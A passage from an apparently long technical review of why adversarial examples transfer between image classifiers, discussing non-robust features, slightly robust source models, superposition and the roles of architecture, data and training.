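Ilyas and colleagues studied networks that learn from labelled images. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether non-robust features are also useful to networks that learn without labels. They compared ordinary supervised learning with three self-supervised methods:

- contrastive learning, in which a network learns to give two altered versions of the same image similar activations
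- masked image modelling, in which it fills in hidden patches
- diffusion, in which it removes noise from images.

For this they used another construction from Ilyas and colleagues. It changes a randomly chosen photograph until a trained network's last hidden layer responds to it as it does to a second photograph. The new image is then given the second photograph's label. If the network was trained in the ordinary way, the new image still looks like the first photograph, and only faint patterns in it match the label. If the network was adversarially trained, visible features match the label too.

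Li and colleagues trained each method on these images and added a linear classifier. They then divided the classifier's accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieves with natural images. On CIFAR-10, the robust images scored at least 0.791 with all four methods. The lowest score for the non-robust images was 0.307, although Ilyas and colleagues' own results with supervised learning correspond to a score of 0.823. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for one way of learning and are not truly useful.

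The comparison may be slightly biased against the non-robust images. A supervised network learns to ignore the visible object in them because the object doesn't predict the label. A self-supervised network learns without labels, and the visible object is usually the easiest thing to represent, so the network might miss the faint patterns in these images even if it would use them in natural ones.

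Their transfer experiment does not have this problem. They made adversarial examples on networks trained by each method and tested them on the others. The training method affected transfer much more than the architecture did. Examples transferred well between three supervised networks with different architectures (a ResNet-50, a DenseNet-121 and an Inception-v3), but poorly between a supervised and a contrastive network, even though both were ResNet-50s.

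This limits what the data can explain. Networks trained on the same photographs can have different weaknesses if their training objectives differ. Engstrom and colleagues had allowed for this when they wrote that a dataset may contain useful fragile features that not every model learns. Transfer also doesn't depend much on whether a feature is "real" in Li and colleagues' sense, because a shortcut that only supervised networks use would be enough to make adversarial examples transfer between them.

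### Slightly robust source models and feature overlap

Zhang and colleagues explained the success of slightly robust source models as a trade-off between smoothness and gradient alignment. Two years earlier, Springer and others had proposed an explanation based on features.

In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) suggest that many non-robust features are small parts of robust ones. For instance, the texture of a dog's nose is part of the visible shape of a dog. To test this, they trained networks on perturbed, relabelled images, as Ilyas and colleagues had, and tested them on images built to contain only robust features. When each training image was labelled as the class after its own, accuracy on most of these test sets was only slightly above chance on CIFAR-10, at 11.1% to 14.3%, but 21.8% to 24.4% on a nine-class version of ImageNet, where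 chance is 11.1%. Because the visible features in the training images were paired with the wrong labels, learning them should have pushed accuracy below chance. The result therefore supports some overlap between the two kinds of feature, though not a large one.

An image of a dog has many small, fragile features, and two ordinary networks might rely on different ones. A slightly robust network has to give up the most fragile ones and rely more on the larger pattern, which other networks are also likely to use. Springer and colleagues therefore expected slightly robust networks to share more features with other networks than ordinary networks do.

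Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon tested this in a second paper, *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021), using targeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a budget of 16/255. All the source models were ResNet-50s, which differed in the ℓ2 budget of their adversarial training. The table shows how often each target model gave the wrong label chosen for the attack.

| Target | Ordinary source (%) | Training budget 0.1 (%) | Training budget 1 (%) |
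| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-16 | 40.0 | 78.8 | 62.4 |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9 | 84.0 | 67.0 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 39.6 | 68.9 | 53.6 |
| ViT | 3.9 | 33.4 | 36.0 |
| CLIP | 0.4 | 11.2 | 26.7 |

To see whether the networks shared many features or only a few, the team perturbed one photograph until the source's last hidden layer responded to it as it did to a second photograph. They then measured how similar the target's last hidden layer's responses to the two images were. For VGG-16, the average cosine similarity rose from 0.333 with an ordinary source to 0.528 with a source trained with a budget of 0.1, and fell back to 0.333 with a budget of 5. For ViT, it rose from 0.066 to 0.206 and fell to 0.086.

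Springer and colleagues conclude that the features of a slightly robust network overlap with those of every ordinary network they tested, but that ordinary networks may have little in common with one another. This result counts against the simplest version of Ilyas and colleagues' account, in which any two networks are likely to learn similar non-robust features. Springer and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples made on ordinary networks transfer because the networks' features overlap slightly or because a few features are especially vulnerable.

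They attribute the later decline to features that a very robust source ignores but its targets still use. The example with two numbers behaves this way. If its formula also holds for very strong adversarial training, the weights become proportional to 1 and 0.1, and an attack of length 0.2 lowers the ordinary classifier's score only from 5 to 4. But the example does not reproduce the earlier rise, because its ordinary classifiers have no weaknesses of their own that could divert the attack.

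The smoothness account can explain the rise and much of the evidence for overlap. The measure of overlap is a transfer attack, because the team finds each perturbation by following the source's gradients. If a smoother source produces perturbations that transfer better for any reason, the target's responses will also look more alike, even if the networks don't use more of the same features.

Smoothness alone cannot explain why the best source depends on the target. In the table, the convolutional networks were easiest to fool with examples from a source trained with a budget of 0.1, while ViT and CLIP were easier to fool when the source's budget was 1. Examples from ordinary sources failed against adversarially trained targets, and success rose substantially as the source became more robust. A source is equally smooth for every target, so something about the match between source and target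 must matter. Zhang and colleagues describe that match as gradient alignment, and Springer and colleagues as shared features. These may be the same thing, since networks that use the same features in the same way will have similar gradients.

Crawford and colleagues found that sharpness-aware minimisation, which improved source models in Zhang and colleagues' tests, protects a network specifically against bugs. This suggests how smoothness could fit the view that models learn the same features. An attack on a smoother network would find fewer weaknesses peculiar to that network and would have to use more of its perturbation budget on features that other networks share. Nobody has yet tested this directly by smoothing a source model and checking whether its adversarial examples also become easier for a new network to learn from.

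More recent studies of robust models disagree about how much their features overlap with other models'. *Defense That Attacks* attributes the strong transfer from adversarially trained sources to more meaningful features that different models share, and finds the strongest transfer when the target is also adversarially trained. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* finds that the adversarially sensitive regions of robust and ordinary classifiers have almost nothing in common, and that transfer between the two groups is weak. This result is hard to reconcile with a general overlap between robust and ordinary networks. It may fit Springer and colleagues' narrower claim, which concerns slightly robust sources, not those trained to withstand strong attacks.

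## The view that models form the same internal representations

Two networks can learn the same patterns from their training images and still represent them differently. A network's representation of an image is the list of activations it computes at some layer, and the later layers use only that list. According to the representation-based view, separately trained networks represent what they have learned in much the same way, so a perturbation that pushes one network's representation towards a wrong class has the same effect in the other. Non-robust features can still matter on this view, but whether a feature is fragile depends partly on how a network represents it alongside other features.

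### Features that differ by a linear map

Wiedeman and Wang first tested whether networks with very different parameters resist each other's adversarial examples. They trained pairs of convolutional networks with the same architecture on MNIST and added a loss term that pushed the squared distance between the two sets of parameters towards a chosen value between 1,000 and 3,000. They made adversarial examples on one network (the source) with the fast gradient sign method and tested them on the other (the target). The transfer rate, which they define as the share of examples fooling the source that also fool the target, did not correlate with the distance.

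The activations of the two networks at a late layer were almost linearly related at every distance, for both adversarial and clean images. The preprint gives the average correlation as "< 0.975" but calls it a high degree of correlation, so the sign is probably a slip for ">". Wiedeman and Wang (2024), in *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*, also describe the earlier finding as a strong linear correlation. In a separate comparison, they reduced each network's activations to the one direction in which they varied most. One network's value then accounted for 99.1% of the variance in the other's (R² = 0.991).

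They conclude that the two networks extract the same information and differ only by a linear map and a shift. But the networks could differ in other ways and still have a high R². Suppose each network stores two quantities, with variances of 100 and 1. If the networks agree perfectly on the first and not at all on the second, R² is still 100/101, or 0.990. An attacker may well use the second quantity, since a classifier can give a large weight to something that varies little. CKA, the similarity score that predicted transfer poorly in Klause and Bunzel's study, could miss such differences for the same reason.

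### Training two networks apart

To see whether the linear relation matters for transfer, Wiedeman and Wang trained pairs of networks to weaken it. Let Z₁ and Z₂ be tables of the two networks' late-layer activations for a batch of images, with one row per image. Fit Z₂ as a linear function of Z₁ by least squares. If SS_total is the total variation in Z₂ and SS_res is the part that the fit misses, then R² = 1 − SS_res/SS_total. The two networks train together to minimise

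CE₁ + CE₂ + λ[log(SS_total + 0.001) − log(SS_res + 0.001)]

where CE₁ and CE₂ are the usual classification losses and λ is 0.05. Apart from the small constants, the bracket equals −log(1 − R²). It is 0.69 when R² is 0.5, 2.30 when R² is 0.9 and 4.61 when R² is 0.99.

Neither network can lower this penalty by rotating its activations, because the least-squares fit compensates for the rotation. To lower it, the networks have to compute things that are not linear functions of each other. But the second network could do this by adding a lot of variation unrelated to the label, which would lower R² while leaving its classifications, and perhaps its weaknesses, unchanged.

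The penalty reduced R² in the one-dimensional comparison from 0.991 to 0.605. The convolutional pairs averaged 94.5% accuracy without the penalty and 95.4% with it. For fully connected networks, accuracy fell from 98.2% to 96.2%, which roughly doubled the number of errors. The attacks used one step or many, under the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms, with ε from 0.05 to 0.2 on the 0–1 pixel scale. Wiedeman and Wang show the transfer rates only in plots and describe the reduction in transfer as considerable. The reduction shrank as the perturbations grew, perhaps because strongly perturbed images no longer resemble natural digits.

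Since transfer fell despite the loophole, the decorrelation penalty must have changed something that attackers use. Wiedeman and Wang suspected that this was the networks' non-robust features, so they combined the penalty with DVERGE, an earlier method that diversifies those features directly by training the members of an ensemble on specially altered images. They first trained pairs of networks with or without the penalty, then applied a simplified version of DVERGE. After ten epochs, transfer was lower between the networks that had started with the penalty. Either the penalty does something that DVERGE does not, or ten epochs were too few for DVERGE to have its full effect.

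They also built an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. This one had a shared beginning and end but two separate paths in the middle, and they applied the decorrelation penalty to the most compressed layer of each path. They then used a classifier to label both reconstructions, and attacked the system to make the classifier mislabel both at once. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, at least one reconstruction kept its correct label more often than an ordinary autoencoder's single reconstruction did. Having two chances accounts for some of that lead, though under stronger attacks each path on its own also did better than the ordinary autoencoder.

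In the MNIST version, two of the six layers along each path were separate. Accuracy under attack rose when four were separate, and rose again when all six were. Wiedeman and Wang's explanation is that any disturbance arising in a shared layer reaches both paths. This is very direct evidence for shared internals, but the paths in this experiment had actual layers in common. Separately trained classifiers have none, so the result doesn't explain why they behave as if they did.

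The penalty also took a lot of computation. If a batch has no more images than the layer has activations, the linear fit is perfect whatever the networks compute, so the autoencoders needed batches of 500 and 1,250 images. For the 2024 paper, Wiedeman and Wang reworked the method so that it lengthened each network's training, which took roughly six hours, by only about ten minutes. They applied it to ensembles that classify heart rhythms, and on one of two datasets decorrelation alone made the ensemble more accurate under strong attacks.

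### Four classes in two dimensions

Decorrelation can make networks' representations less similar, but it doesn't explain why networks form similar ones. One proposed explanation starts from the limited space networks have for representing features.

A layer with two activations has room for only two perpendicular directions. Suppose a network has to represent the evidence that an image shows a cat, a dog, a horse or a ship in such a layer. It can give each class a direction in the plane, with cat at (1, 0), dog at (0, 1), horse at (−1, 0) and ship at (0, −1), and add up the directions in proportion to the evidence. Storing more features than a layer has dimensions is called superposition. To score "cat", the network takes the dot product of its two activations with the cat direction, which gives the cat evidence minus the horse evidence. This unwanted influence of horse on cat is called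 interference, and it does little harm if few images contain strong evidence for both.

An attacker can exploit it. The table shows an image of a cat before and after a perturbation that changes each of the four quantities by 0.15.

| | Cat | Dog | Horse | Ship |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence, clean image | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Evidence, perturbed image | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
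| First network's scores, clean | 0.80 | 0.40 | −0.80 | −0.40 |
| First network's scores, perturbed | 0.50 | 0.70 | −0.50 | −0.70 |
| Second network's scores, perturbed | 0.80 | 0.40 | −0.40 | −0.80 |

After the perturbation, the evidence for "cat" is still the strongest, so the correct label has not changed, but the first network outputs "dog". Half of the shift toward "dog" comes from horse and ship, which are irrelevant to choosing between cat and dog. A network with four activations could give every class its own perpendicular direction and would still output "cat", by 0.85 to 0.75.

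The second network is the first with the horse and ship directions swapped. It is just as crowded, and it gives the clean image the same scores for "cat" and "dog". But the extra horse evidence now lowers the dog score and the missing ship evidence raises the cat score, so the changes cancel and the perturbation leaves both scores the same. The attack transfers only if the two networks arrange the classes in the same way, so they can have the same amount of superposition and be equally vulnerable without any transfer between them.

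### More superposition, more vulnerability

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis varied the amount of superposition in toy networks that compress 100 input features into 20 activations and then reconstruct all 100. Such a network can store many features per activation when most features are zero on any given input, because collisions are rare, but not when every feature is always present. Gorton and Lewis therefore controlled superposition by training 30 networks on data with between 10% and 100% of the features present. They attacked each network with perturbations a tenth as long as a typical input and measured how much worse the reconstruction became.

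Vulnerability increased with the number of features stored per activation, except for a dip where features sat in opposite pairs, as cat and horse do in the example above. With an older attack designed specifically for these networks, the correlation was about 0.99. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that changing how often features are present also changes the inputs on which the networks are attacked. They argue that this should bias the result in the other direction, because fewer active features leave an attacker fewer routes through the network.

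Gorton and Lewis then ran the experiment in reverse, making networks more robust and measuring the effect on superposition. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per activation in networks trained on the same kind of data. In one pair of networks that they examined closely, the robust network had about half the average interference of the ordinary one. Robust networks also resisted attacks better than their remaining superposition would predict, and Gorton and Lewis suggest that some arrangements of features are less vulnerable to attack than others.

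Nobody knows the true list of features in an image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis measured superposition in ResNet-18 indirectly. They trained sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a layer's activations from a small number of learned features, on networks with four levels of adversarial training. With the same number of features allowed, the reconstruction was better for more robust networks. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign of less superposition and say they cannot think of another change that would have the same effect. But a robust network's activations might vary along fewer directions overall, which would make them easier to reconstruct even if the features overlapped as much as before.

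In the last stage of ResNet-18, a clean image activated an average of 126 of the features the autoencoders had learned, and an image altered by projected gradient descent activated 351. A single-step attack activated only 128. The increase under projected gradient descent would be expected if the attack works by activating many interfering features, although a strong attack might activate more features for other reasons too.

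None of these experiments tested an adversarial example on a second network. The swapped horse and ship show why the amount of superposition alone does not determine whether adversarial examples transfer.

### The best perturbation, and who shares it

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) studied the arrangement of features itself in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They revised the study for the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, and the two versions differ in some experiments and figures.

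Their synthetic task divides the input into k groups of numbers, one group for each class, and the correct class is the one whose group has the largest sum. Each number is either zero or drawn at random between 0 and 1. A two-layer network must compress the input into m activations, where m is smaller than k, and then predict the class. After each attack, the researchers could recalculate the correct class from the sums and count an adversarial example only if the attack had changed the network's prediction but not the correct class.

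The network computes its activations as h = Wx, where the column vᵢ of the matrix W is the direction in which it stores input number i. The score for class c is w_c·h. To turn class a into class b, an attacker wants to raise the difference between their scores. A perturbation δ changes it by

(w_b − w_a)·Wδ = δ·g, where g = Wᵀ(w_b − w_a)

For a given length ε, the dot product δ·g is largest when δ points along g, so the best perturbation is δ = εg/‖g‖. It changes input number i in proportion to vᵢ·(w_b − w_a), which is how strongly that number interferes with the choice between the two classes. In the four-class example, w_dog − w_cat is (−1, 1), and its dot products with the cat, dog, horse and ship directions are −1, 1, 1 and −1, which match the pattern of changes in the table.

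Rotating everything inside the network leaves g unchanged, because a rotation preserves the dot products vᵢ·(w_b − w_a). As in the proof from *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, the activations change but the attack on the input stays the same. The theory's main claim is that separate training runs arrive at internal arrangements that differ by little more than a rotation.

Stevinson and colleagues found that perturbations made by projected gradient descent had an average cosine of 0.92 to 0.97 with the formula, against zero for random perturbations. Close agreement is almost guaranteed in a linear network, because g is the gradient of the score difference and projected gradient descent follows the gradient, so this result isn't strong confirmation. The revised version includes a harder test with Square Attack, which searches at random without using gradients. For 90 classes in 30 dimensions,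 its perturbations had a cosine of 0.55 with the formula, which is much lower but still far above chance.

The vulnerability disappeared when the networks had no superposition. With as many activations as classes, the networks gave each class a perpendicular direction, and 1,000 attacks at every tested strength produced no adversarial examples. In such a network the scores follow the evidence, so any change to the input that changes the network's answer also changes the correct class. The networks became vulnerable again as classes were added. For networks with two activations, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% with two classes to 75.8% with four, 31.0% with six and 11.1% with eight. For networks with five activations and the same ratios of classes to activations, it fell from 92.0% to 33.5%.

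### Correlated data and transfer

Stevinson and colleagues controlled the arrangement of features by changing which ones tended to appear together. In the first condition, all features were independent. In the second, the features of each class were coupled to those of one other class. In the third, the classes formed a ring, with neighbours often active together and distant classes rarely so. A network does best when features that often appear together interfere as little as possible, so stronger correlations leave fewer good arrangements.

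They trained networks from different random seeds. To measure the geometric similarity of two networks, they computed the cosine between every two class directions within each network, then correlated one network's cosines with the other's. The table below gives this correlation for seven classes in two dimensions, from the 2025 version, and the share of attacks on one network that also succeeded on another.

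| Correlations in the data | Geometric similarity | Transfer, 2025 version (%) | Transfer, 2026 version (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.23 | 18 | 5 |
| Between pairs of classes | 0.47 | 32 | 33 |
| Around the whole ring | 0.88 | 94 | 98 |

The networks in the 2025 experiment were all more than 95% accurate, so poor training does not explain the difference in transfer. The most striking result in favour of shared representations is that, with the ring, the same perturbations worked on nearly every network, even though each started from different random weights.

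Did anything else change along with the arrangement? Quite a lot did, I would say inevitably: 

the correlations altered the test inputs as well as the networks. In the ring, the strongest rival of the correct class is usually a neighbour that is active at the same time. The correct class therefore probably wins by less, and a perturbation has less ground to cover. The likeliest wrong answer also becomes the same in every network. Both effects would raise transfer even between networks with different arrangements. Random perturbations of the same size, tried in all three conditions, would show how much easier the ring's inputs are to misclassify.

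These networks use about the same direction to store a class and to score it, so each score is a sum of the evidence for all the classes, weighted by the dot products between their directions. The arrangement of these directions therefore determines almost everything else about a network, including its gradients, its decision boundaries and its answer to every input. Measuring the geometric similarity of two networks is thus close to testing whether they compute the same function, and if they do, adversarial examples must transfer between them.

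Swapping horse and ship separates some of these factors. The swap does not change the amount of superposition or the length of the gradient, or accuracy if the data are symmetric across classes, but it necessarily changes gradient alignment. The best perturbation points along (−1, 1, 1, −1) in the first network and (−1, 1, −1, 1) in the second, and the cosine between them is zero. The arrangement therefore affects transfer through gradient alignment, so superposition is a possible cause of that alignment rather than a competing explanation for transfer.

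A similar test on trained networks would hold the data fixed. The condition with coupled pairs is suitable because geometric similarity and transfer both varied widely there, with standard deviations of 0.32 and 20 percentage points. If the more similar networks within that condition also shared more attacks, differences between the inputs could not explain the pattern.

It is also unclear how tightly natural data constrain a large network. With 90 classes in 30 dimensions, geometric similarity was 0.17 for independent features, 0.25 for coupled pairs and 0.80 for the ring. At that size, pairwise correlations had little effect, and only the ring, which is unusually rigid, still produced similar arrangements.

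### Image classifiers with a narrow layer

In 2025, Stevinson and colleagues trained a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 from five random seeds. They froze each network and replaced its final layer with a bottleneck, so that the network had to score the ten classes from only 2, 3, 5 or 10 activations. As the bottleneck narrowed, attacks transferred more often between the networks. The networks also arranged the classes similarly, with cat and dog close together.

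This directly measures transfer between image models, though only between copies of one architecture. But accuracy on clean images fell from 81% with ten activations to 54% with two, and the networks also became easier to fool relative to their accuracy. As with the random forests, an easily fooled target can raise the transfer rate by itself.

The 2026 version trains the bottleneck together with the rest of the network and adds other architectures and datasets. It measures how closely an attack's profile across the classes in the input matches its profile in the bottleneck, leaving out the original and target classes. For the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, with an attack budget of 8/255, the correlation was 0.78 with two activations in the bottleneck and 0.30 with ten. It fell similarly for a ResNet-50 and for MLP-Mixer, an architecture without convolution or attention. Attacks on crowded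 layers thus follow the arrangement of the classes, but the 2026 version gives no transfer rates between image models, so the link to transfer is an inference.

A result in the same version limits the theory. Increasing the bottleneck from two activations to ten raised the vision transformer's clean accuracy from 57.6% to 89.1%, but raised its accuracy under attack, with a budget of 2/255, only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Ten activations are enough to give ten classes perpendicular directions, and such directions had removed adversarial examples from the synthetic task, but the attack still succeeded on about 85% of the images that this network had classified correctly. Crowding in the final layer therefore cannot be the main source of the network's vulnerability, though earlier layers may contain plenty of superposition that the bottleneck does not affect.

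Stevinson and colleagues argue from these figures that adversarial vulnerability is not just a symptom of too little capacity. Accuracy on images with blur, noise or simulated weather rose from 50.2% to 77.2% as the bottleneck widened, in step with clean accuracy, but accuracy under attack did not.

The shared arrangement also disappeared when they started from a vision transformer pre-trained on millions of ImageNet photographs. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was close to 100%, and the classes were evenly spaced in an order that varied from seed to seed. Their explanation is that networks trained only on CIFAR-10 confuse the same pairs of classes and place them accordingly, while nearly perfect networks have no such confusions in common. If the arrangement in the final layer makes attacks transfer, they should transfer poorly between these pre-trained networks, so measuring that transfer would be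 a good test of the theory.

### Vulnerability without superposition

Stevinson and colleagues state that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. Their counterexample is a network that adds two whole numbers and gives the remainder after division by a fixed number. It learns to use sine and cosine waves of a few frequencies, which it stores in perpendicular directions. It answers every valid question correctly, but small perturbations built from waves of the same frequencies fool it. A perturbation the researchers constructed by hand, without gradients, needed a length of 0.22 to fool the network, compared with 0.17 for one found by projected gradient descent.

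Networks trained from other seeds learned other frequencies, and none of the attacks transferred to them. These networks had the same task and architecture and made no mistakes on valid inputs, but they computed their answers differently. This supports the idea that transfer depends on a network's internal workings, at least where those determine how it responds to inputs outside its training data. The evidence would be even stronger if attacks did transfer between networks trained from different seeds that learned the same frequencies.

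### The same geometry in different coordinates

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* found that attacks on hidden layers, unlike attacks on pixels, mostly fail to transfer. The four-class example shows how this can happen even if networks share representations. For the clean image of a cat, the first network's two activations are (0.8, 0.4). Adding (−0.3, 0.3) to them gives (0.5, 0.7), which the network labels "dog".

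If the whole arrangement is rotated by 90 degrees, cat lies at (0, 1) and dog at (−1, 0). The activations for the clean image become (−0.4, 0.8), and the network gives every image the same scores as before. Adding the same (−0.3, 0.3) now gives (−0.7, 1.1), which raises the cat score from 0.8 to 1.1 and leaves it above the dog score of 0.7, so the attack fails. The attacker should have added (−0.3, −0.3), but would have to know the rotation to work that out, whereas perturbing the pixels doesn't require knowing it.

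Experiments that join parts of different networks show the same thing on real photographs. *Understanding Image Representations by Measuring Their Equivariance and Equivalence* connected the first layers of one convolutional network to the later layers of another, trained separately on ImageNet. When the layers were connected directly, the hybrid got more than 99% of images wrong. With a learned map between the two parts, it worked well for joins up to the fourth convolutional layer. The fifth layer was less interchangeable, and the deepest layers matched poorly when one network had been trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet.

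## Which shared ingredient matters: data, architecture or training

The mismatch between networks trained on places and on ImageNet shows that training data affect a network's internals, but architecture and training procedure may affect them too. Experiments that vary one of the three at a time can show which ones two models must share for adversarial examples to transfer between them.

Adversarial examples can fail to transfer even between networks that share data, architecture and training, as the low transfer rates between Katzir and Elovici's near-identical networks showed. Researchers who train only one network per condition can therefore mistake chance differences between networks for an effect of architecture or data.

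### Architecture and kind of model

Some classifiers use hand-designed features instead of learned ones. One example, the histogram of oriented gradients, describes an image by the directions of its edges. It divides a greyscale image into cells and, within each cell, adds up how strongly the brightness changes in each of a few directions. (These are gradients of brightness, not of a model's loss.) With cells of 8 × 8 pixels and six directions, a 64 × 64 image becomes 384 numbers. If perturbations made for a neural network also fooled a classifier that takes only these numbers as input, learned representations could not be the shared ingredient.

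Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, used VGG-16, a neural network, to make adversarial examples from CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 64 × 64 pixels. They tested these on a nearest-neighbour classifier, a decision tree, a linear support vector machine and a kernel support vector machine, which can draw curved boundaries. With a single-step attack and a budget of 4/255, these classifiers lost between 16.6% and 59.1% of their original accuracy, depending on the classifier and the histogram settings. AlexNet, another neural network, lost 14.4%. They conclude that adversarial vulnerability is a fundamental property of image classification systems.

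Their controls are too weak to support that conclusion. They did not test random noise of the same size, so some or all of the loss could come from ordinary damage to the histograms. They also attacked the same images that the classifiers had trained on. The accuracies in the table, for one histogram setting, show why this matters. The held-out figures come from cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a classifier on part of the data and tests it on the rest.

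| Classifier | Clean training images (%) | Clean held-out images (%) | Perturbed training images (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nearest neighbour | 54.3 | 26.9 | 30.4 |
| Decision tree | 35.2 | 23.4 | 20.8 |
| Linear support vector machine | 42.0 | 41.3 | 27.4 |
| Kernel support vector machine | 74.3 | 33.4 | 31.0 |

The nearest-neighbour classifier was more accurate on perturbed training images than on clean images it had never seen. Its drop in accuracy may therefore mostly reflect lost memorisation, since even a harmless change can stop a training image from matching its stored copy. The same applies to most of the kernel machine's drop. The linear machine had memorised hardly anything, so its fall from 42.0% to 27.4% is the best evidence that the perturbations made images harder to classify, though random noise might have had as large an effect.

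The single-step attack lowered the histogram classifiers' accuracy more than the ten-step attack in all 32 comparisons. Yet the ten-step attack was much more effective on VGG-16, leaving it with about 1% accuracy, compared with 18% after the single-step attack. Hsain and colleagues suggest that the extra steps overfit to VGG-16. But a single step changes nearly every pixel by the full budget, which ten steps need not do, so it may have lowered the histogram classifiers' accuracy more simply by adding more noise.

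The perturbations may also have been larger than stated. The paper reports an average cosine similarity of 0.83 between the original and perturbed images at a budget of 8/255, but a change that small should leave the similarity above 0.99 for a photograph of ordinary brightness.

*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* varies architecture with much better controls. The researchers trained 60 detectors to classify images of faces as real or manipulated, one for each combination of six architectures (three convolutional networks and three transformers), two kinds of pretraining and five training sets. They then perturbed 2,000 manipulated images, with a budget of 8/255, to make a source detector classify them as real.

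The table shows how many percentage points each shared property added to the transfer rate when they compared otherwise matched pairs of detectors.

| Shared property | AutoAttack | Margin attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact architecture | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Architecture family (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 | 7.1 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training set | 3.2 | 19.0 |

AutoAttack is a standard combination of attacks. The margin attack looks for a perturbation that fools the source classifier by a clear margin even after small random rotations, shifts, changes of scale and added noise. The margin attack transferred more often overall, at an average of 19.5% compared with 7.2% for AutoAttack.

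If models learn the same fragile features, that could explain why shared data mattered more under the margin attack. In Crawford and colleagues' experiments, random flips and crops undid most perturbations that worked on only one network. An attack that must survive random transformations would probably avoid such perturbations and rely more on features that different networks learn from the same data. The two attacks differ in several ways, so the margin requirement may also contribute.

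Some of the 22-point effect of exact architecture may also come from inherited weights rather than the design, because two detectors with the same architecture and pretraining presumably started from the same pretrained weights. Comparing the effect in pairs with the same pretraining to the effect in pairs with different pretraining would help separate the two. Belonging to the same broad family, which does not involve shared weights, had a much smaller effect.

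### Training data

The deepfake detectors were pretrained on either ImageNet or a face-recognition dataset. Under the margin attack, sharing the same kind of pretraining mattered slightly more than sharing the final training set, so later training apparently did not erase the weaknesses from pretraining. But the two kinds of pretraining differed in their task as well as their images.

For the final stage, four of the training sets each covered one kind of manipulation: swapping faces, transferring expressions, generating whole faces or editing them. The fifth combined all four. Under the margin attack, adversarial examples transferred between detectors trained on the combined set and the face-swapping, expression and generation detectors at rates of 24% to 34%, but the rates were only 13% to 14% with the face-editing detectors. The combined set included the face-editing images too, so overlap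 alone does not determine the rate. All five sets also drew on the same collection of faces, so even detectors trained on different sets had a good deal in common.

Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, varied the overlap in training data more directly. They gave the source and target networks the same architecture and trained each on half of a dataset, so they could vary the share of common images from none to all without changing the size of either training set. They also varied how many classes the two networks had in common, and measured an attack's success by how much the target's accuracy fell.

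Transfer success did not rise with training-data overlap as expected, and the pattern differed between datasets. This counts against the idea that transfer depends on the models being trained on the same photographs. It counts less against the view that models learn the same features, because both halves of the data come from one collection, like Papernot and colleagues' disjoint training sets.

The wrong answers available to each network complicate the results for classes. Suppose the source is trained on two breeds of dog and the target on only one. The easiest way to fool the source may be to make it confuse the two breeds, but the target cannot make that error because it lacks one of the labels. Richards and colleagues therefore ran the attack repeatedly with randomly chosen classes hidden from the source and averaged the perturbations. Success then followed a more predictable pattern,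 so some of the earlier irregularity probably came from which wrong answers were available rather than from how similarly the two networks processed images.

Zhang and colleagues found that altering a source's training images, for instance by blending them, reduces its gradient alignment with ordinary targets. They then asked whether this would still hold if the target had also trained on altered images. On average across various target datasets, sources trained on ordinary images were still better aligned. That average doesn't show whether a source and target trained with the same alteration would align best, which would test the role of shared data more directly.

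The clearest evidence that data can control transfer still comes from experiments in which researchers designed the data themselves. Tramèr and colleagues removed transfer with a two-pixel pattern, and Stevinson and colleagues made it almost universal with correlated classes.

### The course of training

*Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (BenShmuel, 2022) found that two networks' adversarial directions can align before either network's accuracy rises above chance. BenShmuel trained pairs of networks to tell cats from dogs, starting them from different random weights and using different images for each network at each early step. Before training, their adversarial directions were almost perpendicular. After a single step on 128 images, the average angle in one pair of fully connected networks had dropped below 40 degrees. Both networks' accuracy was still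 50%, and it began to improve only at step 3 in one and step 10 in the other. If networks became vulnerable to the same perturbations by learning the same useful features, their adversarial directions should instead align as their accuracy improves.

Such an angle is very unlikely to arise by chance. Among 100,000 pairs of random vectors with 3,072 components, the smallest angle BenShmuel found was 85.29 degrees. He also saw early alignment in convolutional networks, including a VGG-11 trained to distinguish goldfish from white sharks in ImageNet photographs.

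His explanation concerns the weights of the first layer. Let w_j be the weights of unit j in that layer and xᵢ the images in a batch. With plain gradient descent and learning rate η, one step changes the weights by

Δw_j = −η Σᵢ c_ij xᵢ

where the numbers c_ij depend on the rest of the network. The change is therefore a weighted sum of training images. The input gradient that an attacker follows is in turn a weighted sum of the first layer's weights:

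∇ₓL = Σ_j b_j w_j

Once the changes outweigh the random starting weights, the input gradient also becomes roughly a weighted sum of training images. Each image can be written as xᵢ = m + rᵢ, where m is the average image and rᵢ is how that image differs from it. Any weighted sum of the images then contains some multiple of m, unless the coefficients sum to zero. Two networks trained on entirely different photographs can therefore have similar gradients. BenShmuel's measurements fit this account. The first-layer changes in two separate networks were on average 74 to 76 degrees apart, compared with about 89 degrees for random vectors.

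The training algorithm affects how quickly this happens. BenShmuel mostly used Adam, whose first step changes each weight by almost exactly the learning rate, however small the gradient is. A common default sets the starting weights for 3,072 inputs between −0.018 and 0.018, so a step of 0.01 is comparable in size. Plain gradient descent takes smaller steps and needed a higher learning rate to show the effect clearly.

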